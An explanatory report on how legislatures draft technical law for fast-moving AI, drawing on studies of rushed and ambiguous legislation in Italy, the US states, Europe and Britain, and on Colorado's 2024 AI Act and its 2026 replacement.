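# Technical expertise and deliberation time in lawmaking on fast-moving AI capabilities

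## How legislatures write technical law, and why AI is hard to write law for

Technical lawmaking turns a policy about a technology into text that companies, regulators and courts must follow. Legislatures have long done this for drugs, aircraft and power stations. In the last few years they have begun to do it for artificial intelligence, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Few legislators or their staff have technical training. The models also change within months, while a bill can take a year or more to pass and even longer to amend. How much these problems affect a law depends on who writes the text, who checks it and how much time they get.

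### Who writes a bill and who checks it

In the US Congress, a bill usually begins with a member's office or committee staff, who decide the policy. Attorneys in the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel, who serve both parties, then put it into statutory language. These attorneys know how to write law, but they depend on the member's staff to tell them which AI systems it should cover, and the staff may have little guidance themselves. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes aides who ask for help with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

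Congress has its own advisers. The Congressional Research Service explains the background, the Government Accountability Office audits programs and assesses technologies, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates costs. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, also speaking to Transformer, contrasts this with parliamentary systems, where civil servants in the executive do more of the policy work. Congress has to write its own laws, and it closed its dedicated technology office in the 1990s.

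A bill spends most of its time waiting. Committees may hold hearings and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text, but most bills never get that far. House leaders decide which of the remaining bills reach the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on a contested bill generally takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text before it goes to the president, and a bill that has not cleared both by the end of the two-year Congress expires.

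State legislatures follow broadly the same process in less time. A nonpartisan drafting office generally writes the text, and committee staffs are often small. Many states have part-time legislators and sessions of only a few months, so bills pile up before fixed deadlines. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) lists 46 legislatures convening in 2026. The other four, in Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas, meet every other year. If one of those four passes a law with a mistaken definition, the mistake stands until the next regular session unless someone calls a special one.

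The European Union does more of its technical work before a law is proposed. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Its civil servants draft the text after consultations and, for major proposals, an impact assessment, a structured study of the law's likely effects and the alternatives. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, then each decide on their amendments. Negotiators from both meet with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to agree on one version. This commonly takes a year or more, and the institutions seldom run a fresh impact assessment on the result. A definition that was studied carefully in the Commission's draft can therefore become law in a changed form that received very little study.

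### Statute, delegated rule and guidance

A drafter also has to choose whether to put each detail in a statute, a delegated rule or guidance. A statute is a law the legislature passes, and only another statute can change it. A delegated rule is a binding rule that a regulator or the executive makes under a power granted by statute. US agencies usually make these rules by notice and comment, which means they publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them in the final version. In the EU, the Commission adopts delegated and implementing acts, and Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Guidance explains how a regulator reads the law. It does not bind companies, but a company that ignores it risks a court agreeing with the regulator.

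Suppose a statute requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. A delegated rule lists the abilities, and guidance describes a test that the regulator considers good enough. If the test becomes outdated, the regulator can rewrite the guidance in weeks. If the list of abilities is wrong, the regulator has to go through notice and comment again. If the word "release" leaves out a powerful model that a company uses only internally, the regulator can do very little, and the legislature has to amend the statute. Guidance is the fastest to correct, but legislators don't vote on it and nobody can fully rely on it in court.

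### What makes a law accurate

The accuracy of a law is how well its definitions, thresholds and duties match the systems and risks that lawmakers meant to cover, both when it passes and afterwards. An accurate law can still be unwise, because the legislature may have chosen the wrong danger to address.

A law can be wrong when it is passed. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI from helping anyone make a pathogen, so it imposes duties on "chatbots able to answer questions about biology". The law would cover every homework chatbot that can answer biology questions, but not a protein-design model without a chat window. A biologist reviewing the draft could have caught the error in an afternoon.

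A law that was right when it passed can also become outdated. For example, a law might require developers to have a person read a sample of each model's written reasoning before release. This would work while models write out their reasoning. But if two years later the strongest models solved most hard problems without doing so, developers could comply in full by reading almost nothing. Better advice before the vote might not have helped, since the drafters described the technology of their day correctly.

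Other laws fail because nobody can apply their wording. A law might ban the release of any model that is not "fully explainable" while researchers have no agreed test for explainability. This would leave developers unable to tell whether they comply and regulators unable to prove a violation until a court defined the term, perhaps years later.

These problems need different remedies. More expertise during drafting would have fixed the problem with the biology chatbots. The duty to read written reasoning needed a way to change the law later, and the "fully explainable" requirement needed a test that someone could already run.

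A law can fail in more than one of these ways at once. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gives an example from American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress tied areas' clean-up duties to the ozone standard of the time, sorting polluted areas into classes by ozone readings averaged over one hour. It made no allowance for a new standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. In 1997 the agency adopted an eight-hour standard, which the classes did not fit. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which decided it in 2001. New science overtook this law, but its drafters had reason to expect a new standard.

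### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why such errors are hard to avoid. Early in a technology's life, governments can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

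More study cannot fully remove the early ignorance. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people build products from it, deploy them at scale and embed them in social and economic life. That embedding also makes the technology expensive to control. Once hospitals and banks run on a system, banning it means rebuilding their operations, whereas a ban at the start would have cost little.

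Collingridge proposed ways around the dilemma he described, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect the rest of his work. He recommended keeping several technical options open, making performance less sensitive to error, reducing the dogmatism of experts, and above all preferring decisions that people can correct. This suggests that a drafter choosing between two rules that look equally good should prefer the one whose mistakes will show sooner and be easier to undo.

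*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions whether the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power still hold. For frontier AI models, the assumption about timing looks the weakest, because developers replace these models every few months and there is no single early period followed by a single late one. A law may arrive late for the models already on sale but early for their successors. Its drafters use evidence about current models to write duties that will mostly apply to the next generation.

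The pacing problem, which gave the 2011 book its subtitle, is that law changes more slowly than technology. Andrew Askland observes in the introduction that regulations often address an earlier version of a technology that has since changed. Gary Marchant adds in his chapter that the gap has widened because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades while technologies have sped up. As a result, some existing rules are outdated, and some new problems have no rules at all.

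Askland considers and rejects the idea that law should wait until a technology nears the market, partly because lawmakers who follow a technology from the start learn it more easily, and partly because of lock-in, where other systems come to depend on a design and the law can no longer prescribe a better one. As early as 1982, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that judges revise outdated statutes, because he thought agencies saw too narrowly and industry could capture them. Askland doubts that people wary of judicial power would accept this. Marchant lists more conventional remedies, including faster rulemaking, scheduled reviews, broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions, and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it.

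The pacing problem is a reason to legislate faster, but on Collingridge's account, legislating faster may only mean guessing earlier. Both ideas make it valuable to be able to correct a law after it passes, and a law on AI can need correction very soon.

### A test that lasted fourteen months

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems for comparing AI models. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

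Suppose that in July 2025 a legislature had defined "advanced AI" as any system scoring at least 50% on Tier 4. The threshold would have looked cautious, since no model came near it. Within 14 months the leading model was close to the maximum score, and the definition would have stopped working, because a test cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger successor when both reach the maximum. Epoch also revised the problems, so a court would have had to decide which version the statute meant.

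One benchmark does not measure the pace of AI as a whole, and a legislature is more likely to use a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used in training. Such thresholds also become outdated, but in a different way. Still, 14 months is a short time for a legislature. The four legislatures that skip 2026 had finished their regular sessions when Tier 4 appeared and do not open the next ones until early 2027, so the test's whole useful life fell between sessions.

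### The load in 2026

The volume of bills limits how closely anyone can check them. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts under 200 state bills on AI in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Transformer reports 1,346 bills in 48 states for 2026 by June. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives more than 1,500, but in only 45 states. A higher total from fewer states suggests that the two tallies use different definitions of an AI bill, so the gap between them does not measure growth. The figure of 48 states also calls for some caution, because only 46 legislatures were due to open this year. The latest survey, Jones's *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026), dates from December 1 and reports AI legislation in nearly every state with an active session, but gives no new total.

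Far fewer bills become law. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 state AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. Only a few concern frontier models. Companion chatbots were the most active subject, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws, most of which build on two that California and New York passed in 2025. Borrowing tested text makes sense for a small staff because it saves work, but it can also spread a poor definition to many states, and each legislature must then fix its own law.

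In Congress, the delay comes after committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the House then left until after the November midterm elections. Before leaving that week, it voted for a bill on the costs of AI data centers, which *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (Santaliz, 2026) describes as a tangible response to a pre-election flashpoint. Senators of both parties also expected no action on AI safety, according to *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mark Warner, a Democrat, said "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", and Rick Scott, a Republican, pointed to an unfinished budget.

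None of the major federal bills on frontier AI had become law by December 4, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending then, with definitions they wrote for the models of 2026.

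## Whether rushed bills become worse laws

Legislators who run short of time can let a bill die or pass it with less checking than they would like. Few people have tested whether less checking makes for worse law, though it seems obvious that it does. David Miers, a law professor at Cardiff University, said in evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) that it was "quite remarkable how little academic work there is" on emergency bills. Since then, researchers have studied thousands of laws at a time. Most measured something related to haste, such as how long politicians expect to stay in office, rather than haste itself, and they defined a good law in several ways.

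### How researchers judge the quality of a law

Drafting style is the easiest part of a law's quality to measure. A program can count features that make text hard to follow, such as long sentences and references to other laws, in every law a country has passed. These counts don't measure whether the substance of a law is sound. For example, a duty on "any model trained with more than 10²⁰ FLOP" (floating-point operations, the unit of training computation) is short and clear, but it would cover models that a single modern AI chip can train in a few days.

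Language models can now look for vague wording as well. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), Llama 3.3 flagged 312 passages in 20 much-debated Greek laws, most often for terms like "reasonable timeframe". Running it three times on five of the laws gave nearly the same mix of problems, so it is consistent but not necessarily right. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), language models failed when simply asked to rate the ambiguity of deliberately difficult examples. Lawmakers also sometimes choose a flexible word on purpose, so that a rule can cover situations they cannot foresee.

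Another measure is how soon the legislature amends a law. An amendment within a year or two may mean that the drafters made a mistake, but it may also mean that a new majority disliked the policy or that the legislature was keeping the law up to date. If a legislature raises a compute threshold after 18 months because ordinary models have started to cross it, the law is working as it should. A law that goes unamended for five years may be excellent, or so outdated that everyone ignores it.

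Disagreement between courts is better evidence of unclear wording. If lower courts read a provision one way and the highest court reads it differently, people could not have known in advance what it required. This measure only covers laws that people litigate, and rulings take years, so it is of little use for judging a new AI statute. Courts can also disagree because a careless one misread a clear law.

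The most important test is whether the law did what the legislature wanted. openDemocracy's *Reforms in Italy* describes a law that parliament passed to toughen the penalties for accounting fraud. A few weeks later, Italy's highest court ruled that the law had done the opposite. Few cases are this clear. Usually someone has to work out what the legislature was aiming for and what would have happened without the law. That is too much work for thousands of statutes, so the large studies mostly rely on style, amendments and court rulings.

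### Short terms and poor drafting in Italy

*From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the text of 75,865 laws that Italy issued between 1948 and 2016. For the first four decades of that period, the Christian Democrats led every governing coalition. That system collapsed after the Cold War, and coalitions, parties and whole parliaments became much less stable. The expected parliamentary career of a new member fell from 11.5 years to 6.5.

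The volume of legislation nearly doubled, from 261,000 words per quarter to 475,000, and the average law grew from under 4 pages to almost 13. Sentences became 21% longer. References to other laws rose from about 6 to 12 per thousand words, so readers had to look up more statutes to understand each law. Gerunds, which in Italian can leave it unclear who has to act, became four times as common.

Other things changed in Italy in those years, including the amount of European law it had to adopt. Gratton and colleagues therefore compared Italy with Germany, which joined the same single market but kept a stable party system. They found no clear break in the volume of German law and no rise in cross-references. They also estimated that after a sudden surge in Italian legislation, when parliament passed about 35% more words than usual in a quarter, their index of drafting quality fell by around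 5%. American state legislatures now face a similar load, but in bills introduced rather than laws passed.

### Why a politician would pass a bad law

Gratton and colleagues explain the Italian pattern with a model of political reputation. Each politician has one reform and can either pass it or do nothing. Competent politicians have a good reform with probability p, while incompetent ones always have a bad one. Voters learn whether a reform is good only once officials implement it. Until then, an incompetent politician who passes a bad reform looks much like a competent one who passed a good one.

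Let π be the share of politicians who are competent, and let η be the chance that officials implement a reform before the term ends. An incompetent politician then passes a bad reform with probability

σ = p − p(1 − p)η / [(1 − π)(1 − pη)]

unless η is so high that the risk is not worth taking, in which case σ is zero.

Suppose p and π are both 0.5. If a reform has a 20% chance of being implemented within the term, the fraction is 0.05 divided by 0.45, or about 0.11, and σ is 0.39. If the chance is 60%, the fraction is 0.15 divided by 0.35, or about 0.43, and σ falls to 0.07. If the chance is above two-thirds, incompetent politicians pass nothing.

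The 39% comes from what voters believe. When η is 20%, voters think the sponsor of an unimplemented reform has a 56% chance of being competent, compared with 45% for a politician who did nothing. If the reform is bad, its sponsor has an 80% chance of keeping that 56% rating and a 20% chance of falling to zero, which averages out at 45%, the same as doing nothing. If incompetent politicians passed bad reforms any more often, voters would trust untested reforms less, and sponsoring a bad one would give a politician a lower average rating than doing nothing.

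Shorter terms reduce η because they leave less time to implement reforms. An overloaded civil service also reduces η, and this can become a trap. Bad reforms add to the backlog, the backlog slows implementation, and slow implementation makes it safer to pass more bad reforms. With the same values of p and π, the model's backlog settles at about 0.2 reforms per politician when η is 60% and about 1.8 when it is 20%.

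To test the model, Gratton and colleagues followed Italian members of parliament from 1987 to 2008. Three of the six legislatures ended after two years, which members could largely predict from the government's narrow majority in the Senate. The study used members' tax returns to estimate competence, assuming that more capable people earn more. Relative to their colleagues, less competent members introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws in short legislatures than in full ones. They normally passed fewer laws than their colleagues but caught up in short legislatures. The laws they sponsored were also worse drafted.

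Earnings are a crude measure of competence, since a gifted teacher who enters parliament could count as less competent than a mediocre lawyer. The result for laws passed is not statistically significant under one of the measure's four versions. But the result for bills remains when the researchers drop the most active members or group members by income in other ways.

Gratton and colleagues study short political horizons and do not measure days of debate. They mention that the later laws got briefer discussion in parliament, but give no figures. Short horizons and short debates need not go together, since a legislature with a secure five-year term could still rush a bill through in a week. Still, the model gives a reason to check whether an AI bill's results will be known before its sponsors next face the voters. If the bill's duties start in three years, the sponsors can take credit now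 and leave any failure to someone else. Starting some duties earlier, or requiring a public report on the first results, would make that harder.

### What unclear law costs

Long sentences matter when they make laws harder for courts and companies to understand. Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws*, estimate that Italy's GDP would be about 5% higher if its laws were as clear as its Constitution. Amante, in *So Italy loses almost EUR 110 billion a year*, converts this to almost 110 billion euros a year.

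To reach this estimate, Giommoni and colleagues first measured legal uncertainty by how likely lower courts were to disagree with the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for ordinary cases. Disagreement was more likely when a case involved a poorly drafted law. The likelihood also varied from court to court, so firms in different places faced different amounts of uncertainty under the same national laws.

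A region with unpredictable courts may be poor for other reasons, so simply comparing those places would be misleading. The researchers instead used a reform that merged courts and reassigned firms from one court to another. The firms had not chosen to switch courts, and they kept the same premises and customers. Firms that faced greater legal uncertainty invested less and grew more slowly.

The reform was probably the one of 2013 and 2014, when Italy closed several small courts and all the detached branches and merged them into larger ones (Mocetti, Pesenti and Roma, 2025, *Gli effetti della riforma della geografia giudiziaria sul funzionamento della giustizia civile*). If so, the mergers changed the speed of trials as well as the predictability of judgments. *The Real Effects of Judicial Enforcement* uses the closure of 26 courts at the end of 2013 to study the effects of faster and slower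 trials. A firm that invested more after moving to a new court may have been responding to quicker judgments as well as more predictable ones, so an estimate of the cost of ambiguity has to separate the two.

Independent evidence supports the claim that unpredictable courts do economic harm. Lee and Schoenherr, in *The Economics of Legal Uncertainty*, studied bankruptcy cases in Korea, where courts assign judges at random. More legal uncertainty reduced lending, mostly to high-risk firms. That uncertainty came from differences between judges, so the study does not show that better drafting would reduce it.

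The 5% figure is therefore less certain than the direction of the effect. Reaching it requires extrapolating from firms that changed courts to the whole economy, and from court disagreement to the wording of every Italian law. An earlier version of the work, Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues (2025), put two-thirds of the loss in the past 20 years, which fits the decline in drafting quality that Gratton and colleagues found. But the two teams share three members and both study Italian legislation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups studying different countries.

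### When more law is better

*More Laws, More Growth?* (Ash, Morelli and Vannoni, 2025) examined US state legislation from 1965 to 2012 and found that, at the margin, more legislation led to more economic growth. This is evidence against concluding from the Italian results that good laws are short. Morelli also worked on both Italian studies.

Richer states might pass more laws, so Ash and colleagues needed a source of new legislation that did not depend on a state's own economy. For each topic, they multiplied the amount of law that all the other states were passing by the share of the state's own earlier law on that topic. If other states start passing many laws on telecommunications, for example, a state whose earlier statutes dealt heavily with telecommunications is likely to pass more as well, whatever its economy is doing. This assumes that the topics states legislate on do not follow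 growth. If a telecommunications boom produced both the new laws and the growth, the method would wrongly attribute the growth to the laws.

The benefit came from contingent clauses, which set out what happens in particular circumstances and use words like "if" and "except". It was larger when the local economy was more uncertain. In the working paper, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2020) also found a larger effect in states that started with less detailed law. They explain this by treating a law as a contract that cannot cover everything. Each contingency takes effort to think through and write down, so a sensible drafter writes out the important ones and leaves minor ones to the people who apply the law. More contingencies are worth writing out when the future is more uncertain.

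AI law has many contingencies of this kind. One company may train a model, a second may modify it, and a third may build it into a medical product. A bill that puts duties on "the developer" without specifying which company that is will be shorter than one that covers each case. The longer bill would probably score worse on a count of words and cross-references, but under it each company would know its duties without needing a court to decide them.

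A model by Foarta and Morelli reconciles the two sets of results, according to Bocconi University. Complexity is useful when it makes a policy more precise, and harmful when it hides information or pleases those in power. Italy's unstable parliaments tended to produce the harmful kind. Countries with less accountable government may get the complexity without the benefits, according to a VoxEU column on the American findings written before the journal version came out. The results are also limited as a guide to AI safety laws, because growth is an odd measure of success for a law meant to prevent a rare disaster. Economic legislation also did more for growth than social legislation, according to King's College London.

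### Impact assessments and time in parliament

*Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) is the study that comes closest to measuring deliberation itself. It covers about 2,600 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. For each law, Brenner and Fazekas recorded when parliament first amended it, whether the government had published an impact assessment, and how many days the bill had spent in parliament.

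The researchers report their results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.6 means that, in any given month, a law with an impact assessment that had not yet been amended was 40% less likely to be amended than a comparable law without one. The ratio was between 0.58 and 0.68, a reduction of 32 to 42%, depending on which other factors the researchers took into account, such as the length of the law, economic growth and the strength of the government.

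More time in parliament brought no such reduction. The ratio was about 1.1 and at best weakly significant. Brenner and Fazekas used the logarithm of the number of days, so doubling a bill's time in parliament went with an amendment rate about 7% higher.

The averages hide large differences between countries. These are the ratios for the first amendment:

| Country | Law had an impact assessment | Longer time in parliament |
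|---|---|---|
| France | 0.50 (weakly significant) | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Hungary | 4.40 | 1.95 |
| Italy | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| United Kingdom | 1.30 (not significant) | 0.95 (not significant) |

Laws with impact assessments were more stable only in France and Italy. British assessments were the most thorough of the four countries' but showed no clear effect, which weakens the case for them. Hungary's high ratio is based on only 31 assessments among 1,140 laws, and its change of government in 2010 led to a wave of amendments. Laws that spent longer in parliament had fewer early amendments in Italy but more in Hungary.

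Brenner and Fazekas present these results as associations and do not claim that assessments cause stability. Governments decide which bills to assess. They may choose far-reaching bills that are likely to need amendment anyway, which would make assessments look less useful than they are. But they can also exempt emergency measures, so some of the laws without an assessment were probably rushed in other ways too. This would make assessments look more useful than they are.

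Some of the stability may also be political. Brenner and Fazekas also examined repeated amendments and whether the government had changed sides since the law passed. When it had, laws without an assessment faced a 30% higher rate of amendment, while laws with one were largely protected. When the same side stayed in power, an assessment made almost no difference. If assessments mainly worked by catching drafting errors, they should have helped in both situations. They may instead make a law look technical and well supported, so that the next government leaves it alone. This would help a legislature that wants its policy to last, but would not make the law more accurate.

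The result for time in parliament has several plausible explanations. Contested bills take longer to pass, and their opponents are more likely to amend them after winning an election, which could hide a real benefit of debate. The number of days in parliament also includes time when nobody is working on the bill, which can last for months, as in Congress. Members may also use the extra time to bargain, adding exceptions that satisfy a particular group but make the text less coherent. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it gives a legislature little reason to expect that more time alone will improve a bill.

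### Bills on a fast track

The most direct way to study haste is to look at bills that a legislature openly hurried. In the British Parliament, the usual gaps between a bill's stages add up to a little over two months, but ministers can shorten them if Parliament agrees, according to *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In 2020, the law implementing Britain's trade agreement with the EU went through every stage in a day.

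The House of Lords Constitution Committee listed more than 30 rushed bills in the 20 years before 2009, which Miers put at under 5% of all bills. The committee asked whether there was any evidence that speed had led to "bad law", and it examined individual cases and took oral evidence from 14 witnesses. This kind of inquiry can show how haste causes damage in a particular case, but not how often that happens. It also doesn't compare rushed bills with those that went through at normal speed, which have problems of their own. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the committee that there had been no golden age of lawmaking.

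A statistical comparison would be difficult in any case, because governments fast-track bills for different reasons. The largest group on the committee's list concerned the Northern Ireland peace process. Others responded to terrorist attacks or a banking crisis, corrected a mistake in an existing law, or filled a gap that a court had just found. Bills of the last two kinds were rushed in order to fix bad law. A legislature that never hurried would leave known errors in force for longer, and there would be many such errors in a field like AI.

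The best-known British failure is the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which ministers rushed through after a series of attacks on children. The Institute for Government cites it as a case where the government wanted to be seen to act. The act banned dogs "of the type known as the pit bull terrier" without defining the type. In 1993 a court had to rule that "type" was wider than "breed", and in 1997 Parliament amended the act to give courts more discretion over whether to destroy a dog. Consulting dog breeders and magistrates for a few days might have exposed these problems. But people remember this act because it went badly, and they rarely cite fast-tracked bills that worked.

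New Zealand's parliament has only one chamber, so no second house can catch mistakes in a rushed bill. Its governments can put a bill under "urgency", which lets the House sit for longer and take the bill's stages without the usual gaps. Claudia Geiringer, Polly Higbee and Elizabeth McLeay studied the use of urgency from 1987 to 2010 in *What's the Hurry?* (2011). They distinguished urgency that only gave the House more hours from the more serious kind, which skipped the select committee, where the public and outside experts comment on the text. In 2011 parliament introduced extended sittings, which give governments more debating time without urgency. The study was mainly about procedure, so it is better evidence of which stage to protect than of how much damage urgency did.

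The same distinction applies when a deadline, rather than a formal fast track, speeds up a bill, as happened with AI laws in Colorado and the European Union. Legislative staff or outsiders who know how the technology works can still review a bill that moves quickly.

### Which uses of time appear to help

The evidence favors using time for specific work over simply adding more time. Impact assessments have the best statistical support, at least in some countries, but they have to start early. Brenner and Fazekas note that politicians may use assessments to justify choices they have already made. An assessment of an AI bill is more useful while the bill's sponsors are still open to either option, for example a compute threshold or a list of dangerous abilities. Once the sponsors have announced the threshold, officials have a strong incentive to defend it.

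Testing the wording takes much less time. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* describes a method in which several people apply a rule to the same set of cases, and researchers average how much they disagree on each case. In tests, this distinguished rules that people read the same way from rules that they read differently. A committee could spend a few days asking ten engineers and lawyers which of twenty real systems, based on written descriptions, a draft definition of a frontier model covers. Nobody has yet shown that laws tested in this way last longer. The ten people could also agree on what a definition covers even if it covers the wrong systems, so the sponsors would have to compare the answers with what they intended.

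The disputed cases would show the drafters where a contingent clause is worth writing. If half the group thinks a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the model's developer and half disagrees, the bill needs a sentence that settles the question. The American evidence suggests that this kind of detail is worth the extra length.

Making a bill's text vaguer to win votes seems a poor use of time. The same 2026 study found no sign that ambiguous statements attracted broader support, though legislators often assume that ambiguous wording can unite people who disagree. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. Legislators trading votes may behave differently from the people in that study, but before replacing a clear threshold with "sufficiently advanced", a sponsor should at least check that the change will gain a vote.

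A committee two weeks from a deadline cannot commission a proper impact assessment, but it can still test the bill's definitions and publish the text for outside comment, even if only for a few days. Neither step will show whether the bill's threshold will still make sense in two years.

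## AI laws passed under deadline in Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed its AI Act in four weeks, while the European Union took more than three years to pass its own. Both postponed their act's main duties before they applied, and Colorado later repealed and replaced its act. Speed alone therefore cannot explain the delays. Neither law is mainly about frontier models, but both show that settling a text before working out how companies will comply can lead to postponement.

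### Four weeks in Colorado

Colorado legislators introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on April 10, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill for an Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence*. It covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, companies using them also had to adopt risk-management policies, review the systems every year, tell people when AI was making an important decision about them, and offer an appeal.

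The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 24 and, at 8:08 that evening, adopted without objection an amendment replacing the entire text, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2024). The Senate passed the bill on May 3, leaving the House five days before the session ended on May 8. LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that on the last day the House amended the bill again and passed it 41 to 22, and the Senate accepted the changes and passed it 28 to 7. The legislature took 28 days in all, 14 of them after the committee replaced the text.

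Legislators were still changing the central definition in those 14 days. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), from April, defined "algorithmic discrimination" as a condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk of" unlawful discrimination. The final text, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024), changed this to a condition in which using the system "results in" unlawful discrimination. The change was probably an improvement, so a fast process can evidently catch some drafting errors. The enacted duty of care already covered foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, so the April definition would have required companies to guard against the risk of an increased risk of discrimination.

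The sponsors also had help before April from a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organized by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The bill came out of that group, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. But the group could not determine what Colorado's employers, unions and agencies would accept. The state AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, testified against the bill in the House (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Governor Jared Polis's office had called for a thoughtful approach to a complex technology, and The Colorado Sun (2024) reported doubts that the bill would pass that session.

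After Colorado's AI bill passed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Polis to veto it, complaining that legislators had rushed the bill and that nobody had first worked out which gaps in existing law it needed to fill. Polis signed it on May 17 "with reservations" and asked industry and others to use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). One of his objections was that the act covered discriminatory results whether or not anyone intended them, and he asked the legislature to reconsider that.

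### Two years of repairs

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, more than 20 months after Polis signed it. A companion law, House Bill 24-1468, gave an existing task force on biometric technology and AI new members and new duties, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024). The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, expected the task force to re-examine the act and leave the legislature one more session to amend it.

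The task force reported in February 2025, sorting the disputed provisions by how close the two sides were to agreement. Robert Rodriguez and Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the original act, introduced a bill to amend it. Legislative staff were still revising their estimate of the bill's costs on May 1 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *Fiscal Note*, 2025), and the session ended on May 7 without a deal.

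Polis called a special session that August, partly to deal with the act. Several competing bills failed, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), and legislators agreed only to move the start date to June 30, 2026. One competing bill drew attention to the unfunded costs that state agencies, which also use AI, had estimated for complying with the 2024 act. Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2025) listed these costs among the points on which agencies and analysts differed.

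In October 2025 Polis set up a working group. It included lawmakers and staff from the offices of the governor and the attorney general, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon report that the legislature adopted it nearly word for word. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, passed even faster than the original, according to the dates in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

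| Stage | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 10 | May 1 |
| Senate first passed it | May 3 | May 7 (34–1) |
| House passed it | May 8 (41–22) | May 9 (57–6) |
| Senate accepted House changes and passed it again | May 8 (28–7) | May 12 (34–1) |
| Governor signed | May 17 | May 14 |
| Days from introduction to final passage | 28 | 11 |

Most of the deliberation on Colorado's SB 26-189 happened before anyone introduced the bill. Its supporters testified that the working group had put in six months and hundreds of hours, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). The formal process looks hasty by contrast, since the Senate's policy committee spent less than an hour and a half on the bill and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Fiscal Note* (2026) called its own cost estimate preliminary "due to time constraints".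 In their study of amendments, Brenner and Fazekas used the number of days a bill spends in a legislature, a measure that would not count the working group's time.

### What Colorado changed

The 2024 act never took effect, so its critics could only predict which provisions would be unworkable. Their main target was the duty of reasonable care, which the 2026 law removed. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe this as getting rid of vague standards. Courts apply "reasonable care" in negligence cases all the time, but the difficulty for an employer was that no court or regulator had yet decided how much testing a hiring tool needed to meet that standard.

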